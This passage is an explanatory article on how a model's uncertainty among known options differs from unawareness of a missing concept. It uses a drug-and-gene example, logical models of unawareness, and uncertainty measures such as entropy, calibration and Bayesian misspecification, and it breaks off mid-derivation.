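# Uncertainty among known options and ignorance of a missing concept: can a model tell the two apart?

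## What is the difference between being unsure and lacking a concept?

A predictive model is unsure when it can represent several answers and spreads its probability among them. It lacks a concept when the answer depends on something it does not represent at all. Both conditions can produce the same output. Suppose a model predicts whether a drug will work for a patient, and it learned from hospital records that list age, weight, diagnosis, dose and outcome. Whether the drug works actually depends on a variant of one gene, which changes how fast the liver breaks the drug down. The records do not mention the gene, and nothing the model has learned corresponds to it. For a new patient, the model gives a middling probability. A doctor cannot tell from that number whether the factors the model represents make the patient a close call or whether the model is missing the factor that matters.

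Economists and logicians call the lack of a concept *unawareness*. Schipper (2014), in the survey *Unawareness*, describes it as a "lack of conception rather than the lack of information". A person who lacks information does not know which event occurred, while a person who lacks conception may never have thought of the event. Schipper compares unawareness with risk and ambiguity, an older distinction from the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, a decision maker can list every relevant contingency and assign each a probability. Under ambiguity, the list is complete but the probabilities are hard to determine, and under unawareness, the list is incomplete.

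A person who lacks a concept cannot ask a question that depends on it. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England could wonder whether his country would avoid a war with France, but not whether it would avoid a nuclear war, because he had no concept of nuclear war. It would therefore be a mistake to say he thought nuclear war improbable.

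### Five conditions that can look alike

Small changes to the drug case produce four other conditions, and someone who sees only the model's output may mistake any of them for a missing concept.

Suppose the records do include the gene and this patient's result, but earlier patients with the same profile split about evenly. The model is then *unsure among known options*. Known options are the answers, classes or hypotheses that a model can represent and assign probabilities to. Here they are the right ones, but the evidence doesn't decide between them.

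Or suppose that the model has learned what the gene does, but this patient never took the test. The model then has a *missing input*, meaning that it represents the factor but did not receive its value. Its uncertainty should rise, and often it does. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) reports a test in which language models answered questions with and without the text that the questions depended on. Without the text, repeated answers varied in 175 of 400 cases. In 41 cases, a model that had been right with the text gave the same wrong answer almost every time without it. So even when a model lacks only an input and not a concept, the spread of its answers may not show it.

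A language model that encounters the name of an athlete absent from its training text still has the concept of an athlete. That concept includes attributes such as sport, country and date of birth, and the model lacks only these facts about this particular athlete. The athlete is an *unknown member of a known kind*. The medical counterpart would be a rare variant of a gene whose common variants the model has already learned about.

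In the original case, the *missing concept*, the model has no slot for the gene, so there is no blank to detect.

With words, there is another condition, a *known word with a different concept*, in which the model knows the word but the text uses it to mean something else. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution contract that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in its Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. The question is whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit. Without the definition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra had a sound concept of a trademark but not the contract's, and it answered incorrectly. It answered correctly when given the definition.

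The reason to keep these conditions apart is that each calls for a different repair.

| Condition | What is absent | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure among known options | Evidence that separates the options | More records of similar patients; nothing, if the outcome is truly random |
| Missing input | One value of a familiar factor | The gene test, or a question to the user |
| Unknown member of a known kind | Facts about one item | Looking the item up |
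| Missing concept | The factor or category itself | A new variable or category, and data that record it |
| Known word, different concept | The intended meaning | The definition, taken from the source that uses the word |

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that a chatbot should ask a clarifying question when a request is underspecified and retrieve information when it lacks knowledge, so a single uncertainty score is a poor guide to what to do next. Choosing the wrong remedy can leave accuracy almost unchanged. When Wu and Xiao tested one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on questions about an invented vocabulary, supplying the source's definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%, while having the model instead write its own explanation of each term beforehand raised it only to 71%.

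More data of the same kind can also fail to reduce uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In another region, every label equals a hidden bit, a 0 or 1 set in advance. Even a million examples from the first region carry no information about the bit, so predictions for the second region stay at even odds. A single observation from the second region reveals the bit. The drug model is in a similar position, since more records with the same columns will not reveal the gene, but records with one new column might. However, Young's learner starts with a probability over the hidden bit, so it can represent what it does not know, while the drug model has no way to represent the missing gene.

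In *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) treats an agent as either aware of a proposition or unaware of it, with no degrees between. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use a looser notion of limited awareness that covers both the early industrialists who had no idea of a global greenhouse effect and a person choosing a career who momentarily forgets to consider health. They hold that the line between these cases is far from sharp for decision making. For models, the narrower sense, in which the concept is missing altogether, is the useful one because a forgotten consideration needs only a reminder. New concepts that combine old ones are still a hard case, because a sentence of description may be enough to supply them to a language model. Other concepts, like the electron before the late nineteenth century, are entirely new.

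### The basic measures

A *probability distribution* assigns each option a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. For example, in Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, someone sorts people's politics into liberal, centrist and conservative, and assigns those options probabilities of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 for a friend, Jan.

*Entropy* measures how spread out such a distribution is. To calculate it, multiply each probability by its logarithm, add the results and flip the sign: H = −Σ p log p. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A certain answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit. Jan's distribution has an entropy of about 1.38 bits, against a maximum of about 1.58 for three options. The formula uses only the probabilities of the listed options, so the entropy stays the same even if Jan's politics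 fit none of the three labels.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other figures. Because calibration is a property of averages, a drug model that doesn't represent the gene at all can still be calibrated.

Researchers also want to know whether a score such as entropy is higher when a model is wrong. *AUROC* measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. The result depends on which two groups are compared, so a score that separates wrong answers from right ones very well may still be useless for separating errors due to a missing concept from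 other errors.

The *hypothesis space* is the set of all predictive rules that a model could in principle learn. For the drug model, these are rules that predict an outcome from age, weight, diagnosis and dose. When no rule in the space matches the process that produces the data, statisticians call this *misspecification*. A large neural network can express nearly any rule relating its inputs to the outcomes it is given. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) says that with very flexible learners, uncertainty about the choice of hypothesis space more or less disappears, as long as the rest of the setting is taken for granted. That setting includes the inputs and the list of possible outcomes. Making the drug model more flexible therefore lets it fit any curve through the recorded columns, but does not add a new column.

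Hüllermeier and Waegeman also explain the usual division of uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as with a coin flip. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Their example is the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may give each meaning a probability of one half, as they would for the two sides of a coin. Unlike uncertainty about the coin flip, this uncertainty would disappear if they looked the word up in a dictionary.

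Whether uncertainty from a missing concept counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted by a single feature, which looks like noise, but separate cleanly when a second feature is added. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise notes that measuring additional features can reduce the uncertainty that people call irreducible. Someone who knows about the gene would call the drug model's uncertainty epistemic, but relative to the records the model has, it is aleatoric, because patients with identical records have different outcomes.

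Specialists don't agree on the terms either. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed its options to two candidate models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". This learner has the most epistemic uncertainty possible if the term means disagreement among the candidates, but almost none if it means the number of candidates left. They also cite experiments across a range of methods in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimates measured much the same thing.

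### Why probabilities over known options leave no room for "none of these"

Suppose the person judging Jan now acquires the concept *leftist*. They have learned nothing new about Jan, but there is now a fourth possibility that needs a probability. The first three probabilities already added up to 12/12, so "leftist" had no share, and any share it gets now must come from the other three. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the general situation as dividing a fixed unit of belief among the listed options, so that one option can gain only what the others lose. No part of that unit represents doubt about whether the list is complete.

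*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested "decision models", which take a set of choices and return probabilities that sum to one. When no listed choice was correct, two commercial ones, Jev from TypeSafe AI and d1 from Liquid AI, still answered every time. The average probability of their top choice ranged from 0.49 to 0.87.

The obvious remedy is a *catch-all*, an option that means "something other than everything listed", but a model may give it little probability. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, took multiple-choice questions about videos, removed the right answer and added "None of the above". Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had answered 68.9% of the original questions correctly, chose the new option 33.9% of the time. Qwen3-VL, which had answered 67.0% correctly, chose it 17.4% of the time, or 48.2% when instructed to check each option step by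 step. With neither the extra option nor a hint, nearly all the models pointed out the missing answer less than 3% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The removed answers were ordinary ones that the models could often give, so the result concerns the habit of choosing from a list more than any lack of concepts.

Adding a "none of these" answer could not help the drug model, because "works" and "does not work" already cover every outcome. Pettigrew distinguishes two ways in which awareness can grow, as do Steele and Stefánsson. In *expansion*, a new possibility joins the old ones, as "leftist" does. In *refinement*, a new factor splits the old possibilities into finer ones, as the gene splits "works" into "works, with the variant" and "works, without it". A catch-all for this case would have to be a factor or hypothesis, such as "a cause I have not considered". Steele and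 Stefánsson doubt that an agent could give an all-purpose catch-all definite content.

### Three questions for the evidence

For real models, especially language models, it helps to ask three separate questions. Does any internal signal change when a concept is missing? Does that signal affect the answer, by producing a hedge, a lower stated confidence or a refusal? And is the signal specific to missing concepts, or does it appear with anything difficult?

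A model can have an internal signal that something is unfamiliar without expressing uncertainty in its answers. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under a model. For GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, invented history had 2.5 times the perplexity of real history. Yet the model used phrases such as "not sure" or "perhaps" no more often when answering questions on unfamiliar matters than on familiar ones. GPT-2 was not further trained to behave as an assistant, so this result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

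A score that predicts a model's errors well can easily be mistaken for one that specifically detects missing concepts. Wu and Xiao built a score from a small model with access to the answer key, and it predicted which questions DeepSeek V4 Flash got wrong with an AUROC of 0.85. The score also predicted errors on words used in their ordinary sense, so they conclude that it reflects general difficulty as well as missing definitions.

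Many studies of uncertainty use categories too broad to show whether a model can distinguish a missing concept from other kinds of uncertainty. *U-Space* (2026) looks inside language models for separate directions that correspond to ambiguity, conflicting evidence and incompleteness, but its "incompleteness" category covers both missing information and missing knowledge. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tested whether 18 leading models could tell questions with no unique answer, because of ambiguity or missing information, from questions that exceed what the model can do unaided. Even the best models struggled, and the second category mixes absent concepts with obscure facts and long calculations. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns" but studies only the known unknowns, such as which stock will do best over the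 next ten years. A model can flag that question because it is about the future, even if the model has every concept the question uses. To show that a signal is specific to missing concepts, an experiment has to compare questions that involve a missing concept with equally hard questions that contain nothing unfamiliar.

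## Can an agent know that there is something it has not thought of?

Economists and logicians have studied since the 1980s whether a rational agent could, even in principle, have a signal that is specific to missing concepts. Their best-known result is that in the standard model of knowledge, an agent cannot be unaware of anything. The ways of avoiding this result help show what an agent can and cannot know about gaps in its own concepts.

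### Knowledge as a set of states

The standard model starts with a set Ω of *states*, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An *event* is the set of states in which some claim is true. In each state, the agent considers certain states possible, and it knows an event E if E is true in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E. This set is itself an event, so the agent can know or not know it. With ¬ for "not", ¬K(E) is the event that the agent does not know E, and K¬K(E) is the event that it knows that it does not know E.

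Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. Last night there was a human intruder (state a), a canine intruder (state b) or no intruder (state c). A human intruder would have made the house dog bark, a strange dog would have made the cat howl, and Watson would have understood either noise. In state c he draws no conclusion from the silence, so he still considers all three states possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know this, because he thinks the state could be a, and in state a he would know.

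The economists Modica and Rustichini used this double lack of knowledge to define unawareness:

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E)

The definition separates unawareness from ordinary uncertainty, since someone who is unsure whether it is raining knows that they don't know. But the definition also implies, oddly, that Watson is aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder. He is unaware of a human intruder only in state c, so the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the set {c}. He does not know {c} in any state, and he always knows that he does not know it, so by the definition he is aware of {c}.

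The definition also treats overconfidence as unawareness. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) describes an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when it is losing money and hiding the losses through fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it. He may instead lack the concept of that type of fraud. So a confident error does not by itself show that an agent lacks the concept it is wrong about.

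### The impossibility theorem

Instead of relying on a definition, Dekel and colleagues ask only that unawareness, however one defines it, satisfy three axioms:

- *Plausibility*: an agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event E. In symbols, KU(E) = ∅, the empty set.
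- *AU introspection*: an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ UU(E).

They combine these with *necessitation*, a standard assumption about knowledge. The set Ω is itself an event, the trivial one that is true whatever happens, and under necessitation the agent always knows it: K(Ω) = Ω.

The proof takes four steps. Suppose that the agent is unaware of E.

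1. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of the event U(E).
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), it does not know that it does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, "the agent does not know U(E)" is true in every state, so it is the trivial event Ω.
4. The agent therefore does not know Ω.

In one line, U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω). An agent that always knows the trivial event is therefore unaware of nothing.

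Giving up necessitation does not help much, because models of knowledge usually also assume *monotonicity*, meaning that if E implies F, an agent that knows E knows F. Every event implies Ω, so an agent that is unaware of one thing, and therefore does not know Ω, would know nothing at all.

Schipper points out that necessitation also holds for the usual notions of belief, including "assigns a probability of at least p", because every probability distribution gives Ω a probability of 1. The theorem therefore applies to a model that spreads its probability over a fixed set of options. If unawareness has to satisfy the three axioms everywhere, no pattern of probabilities over those options can represent it.

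### Ways around the theorem

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to a combination of two assumptions. The first is that every claim is either true or false in every state. The second, *event sufficiency*, is that if two claims are true in exactly the same states, an agent that knows one also knows the other, and an agent that is aware of one is also aware of the other. Under these assumptions, "either it is raining or it is not" and "either AIDS exists or it does not" are both true in every state, so they are the same event, Ω. Anyone who knows the first therefore knows the second, even someone who has never conceived of AIDS.

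The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern had already built a model without event sufficiency in 1988. It gives each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows a sentence only if it is on the list and is true in every state the agent considers possible. Two sentences can therefore be true in the same states while only one is on the list. The model also allows "implicit" knowledge of sentences that are not on the list, which Schipper finds very hard to interpret. It is like Isaac Newton saying he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it.

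*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead uses several state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others. In one example, a firm's shares are worth $100. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, and a potential buyer has thought of an innovation that would add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. The states in the richest space describe both the lawsuit and the innovation, while those in other spaces describe only one of them, or neither. The buyer reasons in the space that describes only the innovation, where the lawsuit is neither true nor false.

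Each vocabulary now has its own trivial event, so the proof no longer leads to a contradiction. The buyer does not know the trivial event about lawsuits ("there will be a lawsuit or there will not"), but she does know the one about innovations. All three axioms hold. According to *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011), knowledge also keeps its usual strong properties, except that an agent knows that it does not know something only when it is aware of that thing. However, events no longer obey all the usual rules of logic. Holliday notes that "E" and "E and (E or F)" can be different events, because F may use vocabulary that E does not.

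Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem shows less than its authors claimed. They distinguish *real* states, which represent the situations the analyst wants to describe, from *subjective* states, which are in the model only to specify what the agent knows or is aware of. For example, to model rational people who doubt each other's rationality, an analyst has to include states in which those people are irrational, without predicting that they ever will be. The arguments for the three axioms support them only at real states, but the theorem assumes them at every state.

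With this difference, the result no longer holds. Fritz and Lederman construct a model with three states, one of them real, in which necessitation holds at every state. At the real state, all three axioms hold and the agent is unaware of an event. KU introspection fails at one of the other states, where the agent knows that it is unaware of that event, but that state does not represent a situation the analyst wants to describe.

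They also prove a new impossibility theorem whose axioms need to hold only at the real state. Suppose an agent aware of "E and F" must be aware of F, and an agent aware of "not E" must be aware of E. Any event E is identical to "E and Ω", so an agent aware of any event is aware of Ω. Ω is identical to "not ∅", so the agent is also aware of the impossible event ∅. But ∅ is identical to "∅ and F" for any F, so the agent is aware of every event.

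Fritz and Lederman respond that the first of these principles is plausible for sentences but not for events. As sets of states, "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" are the same impossible event. Someone with no concept of a black hole can still think of that event in terms of sheep. This response keeps the ordinary state space, but the model cannot represent the difference between those two thoughts.

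Holliday also separates events from sentences, and uses the distinction to weaken plausibility. By KU introspection, "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the dog barking" is true in every state, so it expresses the trivial event. Watson knows that event, perhaps as "it is raining or it is not". But he may never have thought about his unawareness, just as a student can think of a number without thinking of every calculation that yields it. Holliday therefore drops the second half of plausibility for any event that the agent knows in no state. The other axioms can then hold alongside real unawareness.

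Another proposal weakens necessitation. In *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024), the agent considers no states possible when it is in a state of unawareness. This removes the contradiction, but the agent then knows nothing in such a state, which is close to the outcome that Dekel and colleagues had dismissed as trivial.

So unawareness can be modeled consistently, but each approach has to change something about states, events or the axioms. Holliday also proves that, in his framework, awareness cannot be defined in terms of knowledge and belief. He gives two models in which an agent knows and believes exactly the same events but is aware of everything in only one of them. If real agents are like this, a complete record of what an agent knows and believes would not always be enough to tell which concepts it has.

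### "I lack this concept" and "there is some concept I lack"

Under KU introspection, an agent cannot know of a particular event that it is unaware of that event, because thinking of the event would make it aware. The agent could still know that there is *something* it is unaware of, and Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson does. In symbols, KU introspection rules out ∃p KU(p), "there is some p such that the agent knows that it is unaware of p", but not K ∃p U(p), "the agent knows that there is some p of which it is unaware".

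Fritz and Lederman show that the second can be true without the first, using a four-state model. In state 1, the agent considers all four states possible and has no concept that separates states 2, 3 and 4 from one another. In each of those three states, it has a concept that picks out the state it is in but none that separates the other two. The agent therefore lacks a concept in every state, and in state 1 it knows this.

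But the agent cannot know which concept it is missing. Any event that divides states 2, 3 and 4 separates one of them from the other two, and in that one state the agent has the concept of the event. The agent in state 1 cannot rule out that state, so it does not know that it is unaware of the event.

An agent can learn that it lacks a concept by hearing the word for it. Dekel and colleagues say that a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS, in the sense that she did not foresee that such a disease was possible. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would still have lacked the concept, but she would have known that she did not know. Language models often encounter unfamiliar concepts as words in a question, and the theorem does not rule out their noticing that they lack the concept. Noticing is harder when the question depends on a concept it does not mention, like the unrecorded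 gene in the drug example.

Some logics represent both conditions but give them the same name. In standard logics of ignorance, an agent is ignorant whether a claim is true if it considers it possible that the claim is true and possible that it is false. Kubyshkina and Petrolo add a topic to each claim and a record of the topics the agent grasps. Their agent is ignorant whether a claim is true if it does not grasp the topic or if it considers both answers possible. The first part of this definition corresponds to a missing concept and the second to being unsure among known options, but a report of "ignorant" does not reveal which part applies. Kubyshkina and Petrolo have also argued that complete ignorance, in which someone cannot entertain a proposition, is not a mental state, because it involves no attitude toward the proposition. If so, there would be no attitude for introspection to find.

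### Acting on what one cannot describe

An agent that knows it may lack a concept can account for this in its decisions. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, develop a theory of such decisions by adding a catch-all outcome, x, to the list of known outcomes. In their example, a patient chooses between an established drug and a newly approved one. Each drug may succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody has imagined, so there are nine possible combinations, only four of which can be fully described in advance.

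The agent gives each combination a probability, and x has a utility, u(x), that reflects fear or excitement about the unknown. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The established drug has a 70% chance of success, and the new one has an 80% chance of success and a 10% chance of x. The established drug is then worth 0.7 and the new one 0.8 + 0.1u(x). A patient who fears the unknown enough to set u(x) below −1 will choose the established drug.

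Karni and Vierø require that every bet can be settled once the outcome is known, so a bet can pay "whatever new thing we discover" only in cases where there is a discovery. After a discovery, x splits into the new outcome and a new catch-all, and the nine combinations in the drug example become sixteen. The agent's sense of how much is still unknown may then shrink, grow or stay the same. Exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised new questions. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the approach to decisions over long periods.

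In this theory, the agent doesn't detect the missing concept. It judges where surprises are likely from experience, such as the established drug's long record without surprises. This judgment can still help the agent choose between options without having to describe what might go wrong. The theory does not specify the probability of x, although statisticians have methods for estimating the chance of encountering something new. Because x is a catch-all for outcomes, it would not help with the missing gene.

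*Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) shows that an agent can also know, after learning something new, that its earlier knowledge was incomplete, but can never know that its present knowledge is incomplete. The paper assumes only monotonicity and that whatever an agent knows is true, without assuming necessitation, and represents incomplete knowledge as ¬K(Ω). If an agent knew ¬K(Ω), then ¬K(Ω) would be true, so the agent would not know Ω. But by monotonicity it would also know Ω, which is a contradiction.

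Rathke proves that an agent cannot know that its present knowledge is incomplete. He concludes further that it cannot know *whether* its knowledge is complete, but this is his interpretation of the theorem. He reasons that introspection finds nothing whether or not something is missing, so the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. The theorem does not conflict with Fritz and Lederman's agent, which knows that it lacks some concept, because the two papers represent incompleteness differently. Fritz and Lederman's agent always knows Ω and lacks particular concepts. In Rathke's model, an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing, so it is less surprising that it does not know its knowledge is incomplete.

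### Why zero probability is not unawareness

An agent unaware of an event has no opinion about it, which is different from giving it a probability of zero. A buyer who gives the lawsuit a probability of zero also gives a probability of one to there being no lawsuit, so that buyer has considered the question and is certain of the answer.

Schipper turns this difference into a test of behavior. An event is *null* for an agent if changing what a choice pays in that event never affects the agent's preferences. Suppose a contract to buy the firm could pay the buyer if there is a lawsuit, or pay the buyer if there is none. A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit ignores the first payment but values the second in full, while a buyer who is unaware of the possibility ignores both. Under this test, an agent is unaware of an event when both the event and its negation are null.

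This pattern cannot occur in a single standard state space unless the agent is indifferent among all its choices, because an event and its negation together cover every state. It can occur with several state spaces, because the buyer values the contract only as it appears in the space she reasons in, and that space does not describe the lawsuit.

The test is hard to carry out because asking the buyer about a payment that depends on a lawsuit would make her aware of the lawsuit. Schipper claims only that choices can reveal unawareness in principle. He notes that a buyer's awareness may depend on whether she has read the contract's fine print. An experimenter would need a similar way to change what the contract pays without drawing the buyer's attention to the lawsuit.

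## What happens to a model's probabilities when a deciding factor is missing?

Suppose in the drug example, 95% of patients who carry the gene variant respond to the drug, and 5% of the others do. Half of all patients are carriers, and carriers do not differ from other patients in age, weight, diagnosis or dose. The response rate in the records is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50. A model that learns from these records will predict 0.50 for every patient, although each patient's actual chance of responding is either 0.95 or 0.05.

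Suppose 10,000 past patients have identical records. The standard error of a response rate p estimated from n patients is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 0.005 here. The model can therefore estimate the rate to within about one percentage point, which leaves almost no epistemic uncertainty.

The usual calculation in bits leads to the same conclusion. A prediction of 0.50 has an entropy of 1 bit. To divide that bit into two kinds of uncertainty, researchers average the entropy over the response rates that remain plausible under the model. They count the average as aleatoric and the remainder as epistemic, or reducible. The plausible rates lie very close to 0.50, so the epistemic part is only about 0.00007 bits. But knowing whether the patient carried the variant would reduce the entropy to 0.29 bits. That reduction of 0.71 bits is about 10,000 times the epistemic part.

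The model's epistemic figure is correct, because it measures how precisely the model has estimated the response rate among patients with this record, and that estimate is very precise. Relative to the recorded columns, the gene's effect is noise. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) distinguishes such noise from quantum events such as radioactive decay, which standard theory treats as inherently random. The 0.29 bits left over in the drug example might also come from factors that nobody has recorded.

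A model can also look confident when a deciding factor is missing. If 98% of the training patients had been carriers, the response rate would have been 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.93. The model would then predict 0.93 for a non-carrier whose true chance is 0.05. The entropy of that prediction is 0.36 bits and its standard error is 0.0025, so both kinds of uncertainty look low. The model is even calibrated, because 93% of the patients who get this prediction respond. The non-carrier's record doesn't look unusual either, though a photograph of an unfamiliar animal might.

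### Two worlds with the same records

In a world without the gene, where every patient's response is a fair coin flip, the records would look the same as in the world with the gene. In both worlds, each new patient has a 50% chance of responding, independently of earlier patients, so any particular sequence of n outcomes has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ.

Any uncertainty score is computed from the records, perhaps with random numbers from training. Since the records have the same distribution in both worlds, so does the score, and its AUROC for telling the two worlds apart is exactly 0.5. This is true of entropy, disagreement between models and any other score, and more records of the same kind do not help.

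A pharmacologist who knows that many genes affect how the liver breaks down drugs might still think the gene world more likely before seeing the records. But by Bayes' rule, the records will never strengthen or weaken that opinion, because they are equally likely in both worlds.

Changing how a model represents uncertainty does not avoid the problem. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance, and they recommend representations such as sets of distributions. In their example, the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a complete deck is 1/52, but an unknown deck may have missing or duplicate cards. A set of distributions can distinguish a well-supported 1/52 from a guess. But if the model computes the set's width from the patient records,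 that width is another score with the same distribution in both worlds. Any extra width would have to come from an assumption that something may be missing.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a related limit on confidence intervals for an individual's probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If the intervals have to be valid without any assumptions about the data, their width has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the sample size. This result is for inputs that never repeat exactly, unlike the identical records above.

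Two outcomes from the same patient would show whether the outcome is random or depends on a factor the model is missing. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model that predicts heads with a probability of 50%. The model may know that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to distinguish two coins with opposite biases. The paper's method trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input and lets it see one response while it predicts the other. If seeing the first response improves the prediction of the second, the model was missing something about the input.

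In the drug example, the pair could be two separate courses of treatment for the same patient. The two outcomes match half the time in the coin-flip world and, if the courses are otherwise independent, 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time in the gene world. The pairs also reveal the size of the gap between the prediction of 0.50 and the patients' true chances. In the gene world, both courses succeed in 45.25% of patients, compared with 25% for two independent coin flips. The difference, 0.2025, is the variance of the true chances around the prediction. Its square root is 0.45, the distance from 0.50 to either 0.95 or 0.05.

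Johnson and colleagues prove in general that a model calibrated on pairs also gives correct estimates of how much the true probabilities vary around its predictions. Each pair has to come from one patient, because the outcomes of two different patients with the same record would match only half the time. Even then, the pairs show only that patients differ in some lasting way that the model does not capture, which could be a gene, a diet or a habit of skipping doses. Some outcomes, such as death, also cannot be observed in pairs because they happen only once per patient.

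When researchers don't have pairs, they often train several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Young tested this with a noisy version of the hidden-bit example, in which labels in the unseen region match the bit 90% of the time. The correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits, however many examples come from the other region. During training, the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 because they all learned the same hedged prediction. That prediction also passes every calibration check, since it matches the true frequency of the labels.

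### Settling on the best wrong hypothesis

The drug model illustrates a more general result about Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each of its hypotheses and raises the probability of those that predict the data well. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that when none of the hypotheses is true, the learner's probability ends up, under certain conditions, confined to a particular set of hypotheses as the data accumulate. This set can contain more than one hypothesis, and the learner need not settle on fixed probabilities within it.

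*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains that, as observations accumulate, probability concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the true process in *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution p and a hypothesis q, this divergence is Σ p log(p/q), the average amount by which the log-probability of an outcome under p exceeds its log-probability under q. It is zero only when the two distributions match. When one hypothesis has a larger divergence than another, its log-probability relative to the closer one falls by a constant amount per observation on average, so its share of the probability shrinks exponentially.

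A learner can therefore become almost certain of something false. In an example from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin: it lands heads 20% of the time, or it lands heads 80% of the time. Suppose the coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. If the learner starts with equal probabilities, then after h heads and t tails the odds in favor of 80% are 4 to the power of h − t. A lead of ten heads makes the odds about a million to one. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, heads or tails will lead by at least ten about 93% of the time, leaving the learner nearly certain of one hypothesis. If the lead later changes, the learner may become just as certain of the other.

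Anyone who compared the favored hypothesis with the data would easily see the error. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time should give about 8,000 heads in 10,000 flips, with a standard error of 40. The actual number will be close to 5,000, about 75 standard errors away. The learner's probabilities don't reflect this misfit because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so any misfit they all share cancels out.

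The drug model can fit its data perfectly. Among rules that use only the recorded columns, "half of these patients respond" describes the data exactly, so the closest hypothesis has a divergence of zero. The coin example has a misfit because no hypothesis on the learner's list allows for a rate of 50%. A missing factor can therefore leave a model with a perfect fit or a very poor one, depending on whether the model can represent the average outcome when the factor is ignored.

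### How bias passes for noise

Misfit can also raise a model's estimate of noise instead of its epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, divide a model's expected error into three parts:

- *Noise* is the randomness in the outcome, given the inputs.
- *Bias* is the gap between the truth and the average prediction of many models, each trained on a new dataset.
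- *Variance* is the scatter of the individual models around that average.

Common methods estimate epistemic uncertainty only from how much models' predictions differ. If every model makes the same mistake, the estimate is low, even though the mistake comes from a lack of knowledge.

The mistake then shows up as noise. Many networks give two outputs for each input, a predicted value and an estimate of the noise around it. They learn the noise estimate from the size of their own errors. If the true average is f(x), the prediction is f̂(x) and the true noise variance is σ²(x), the expected noise estimate is

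(f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x).

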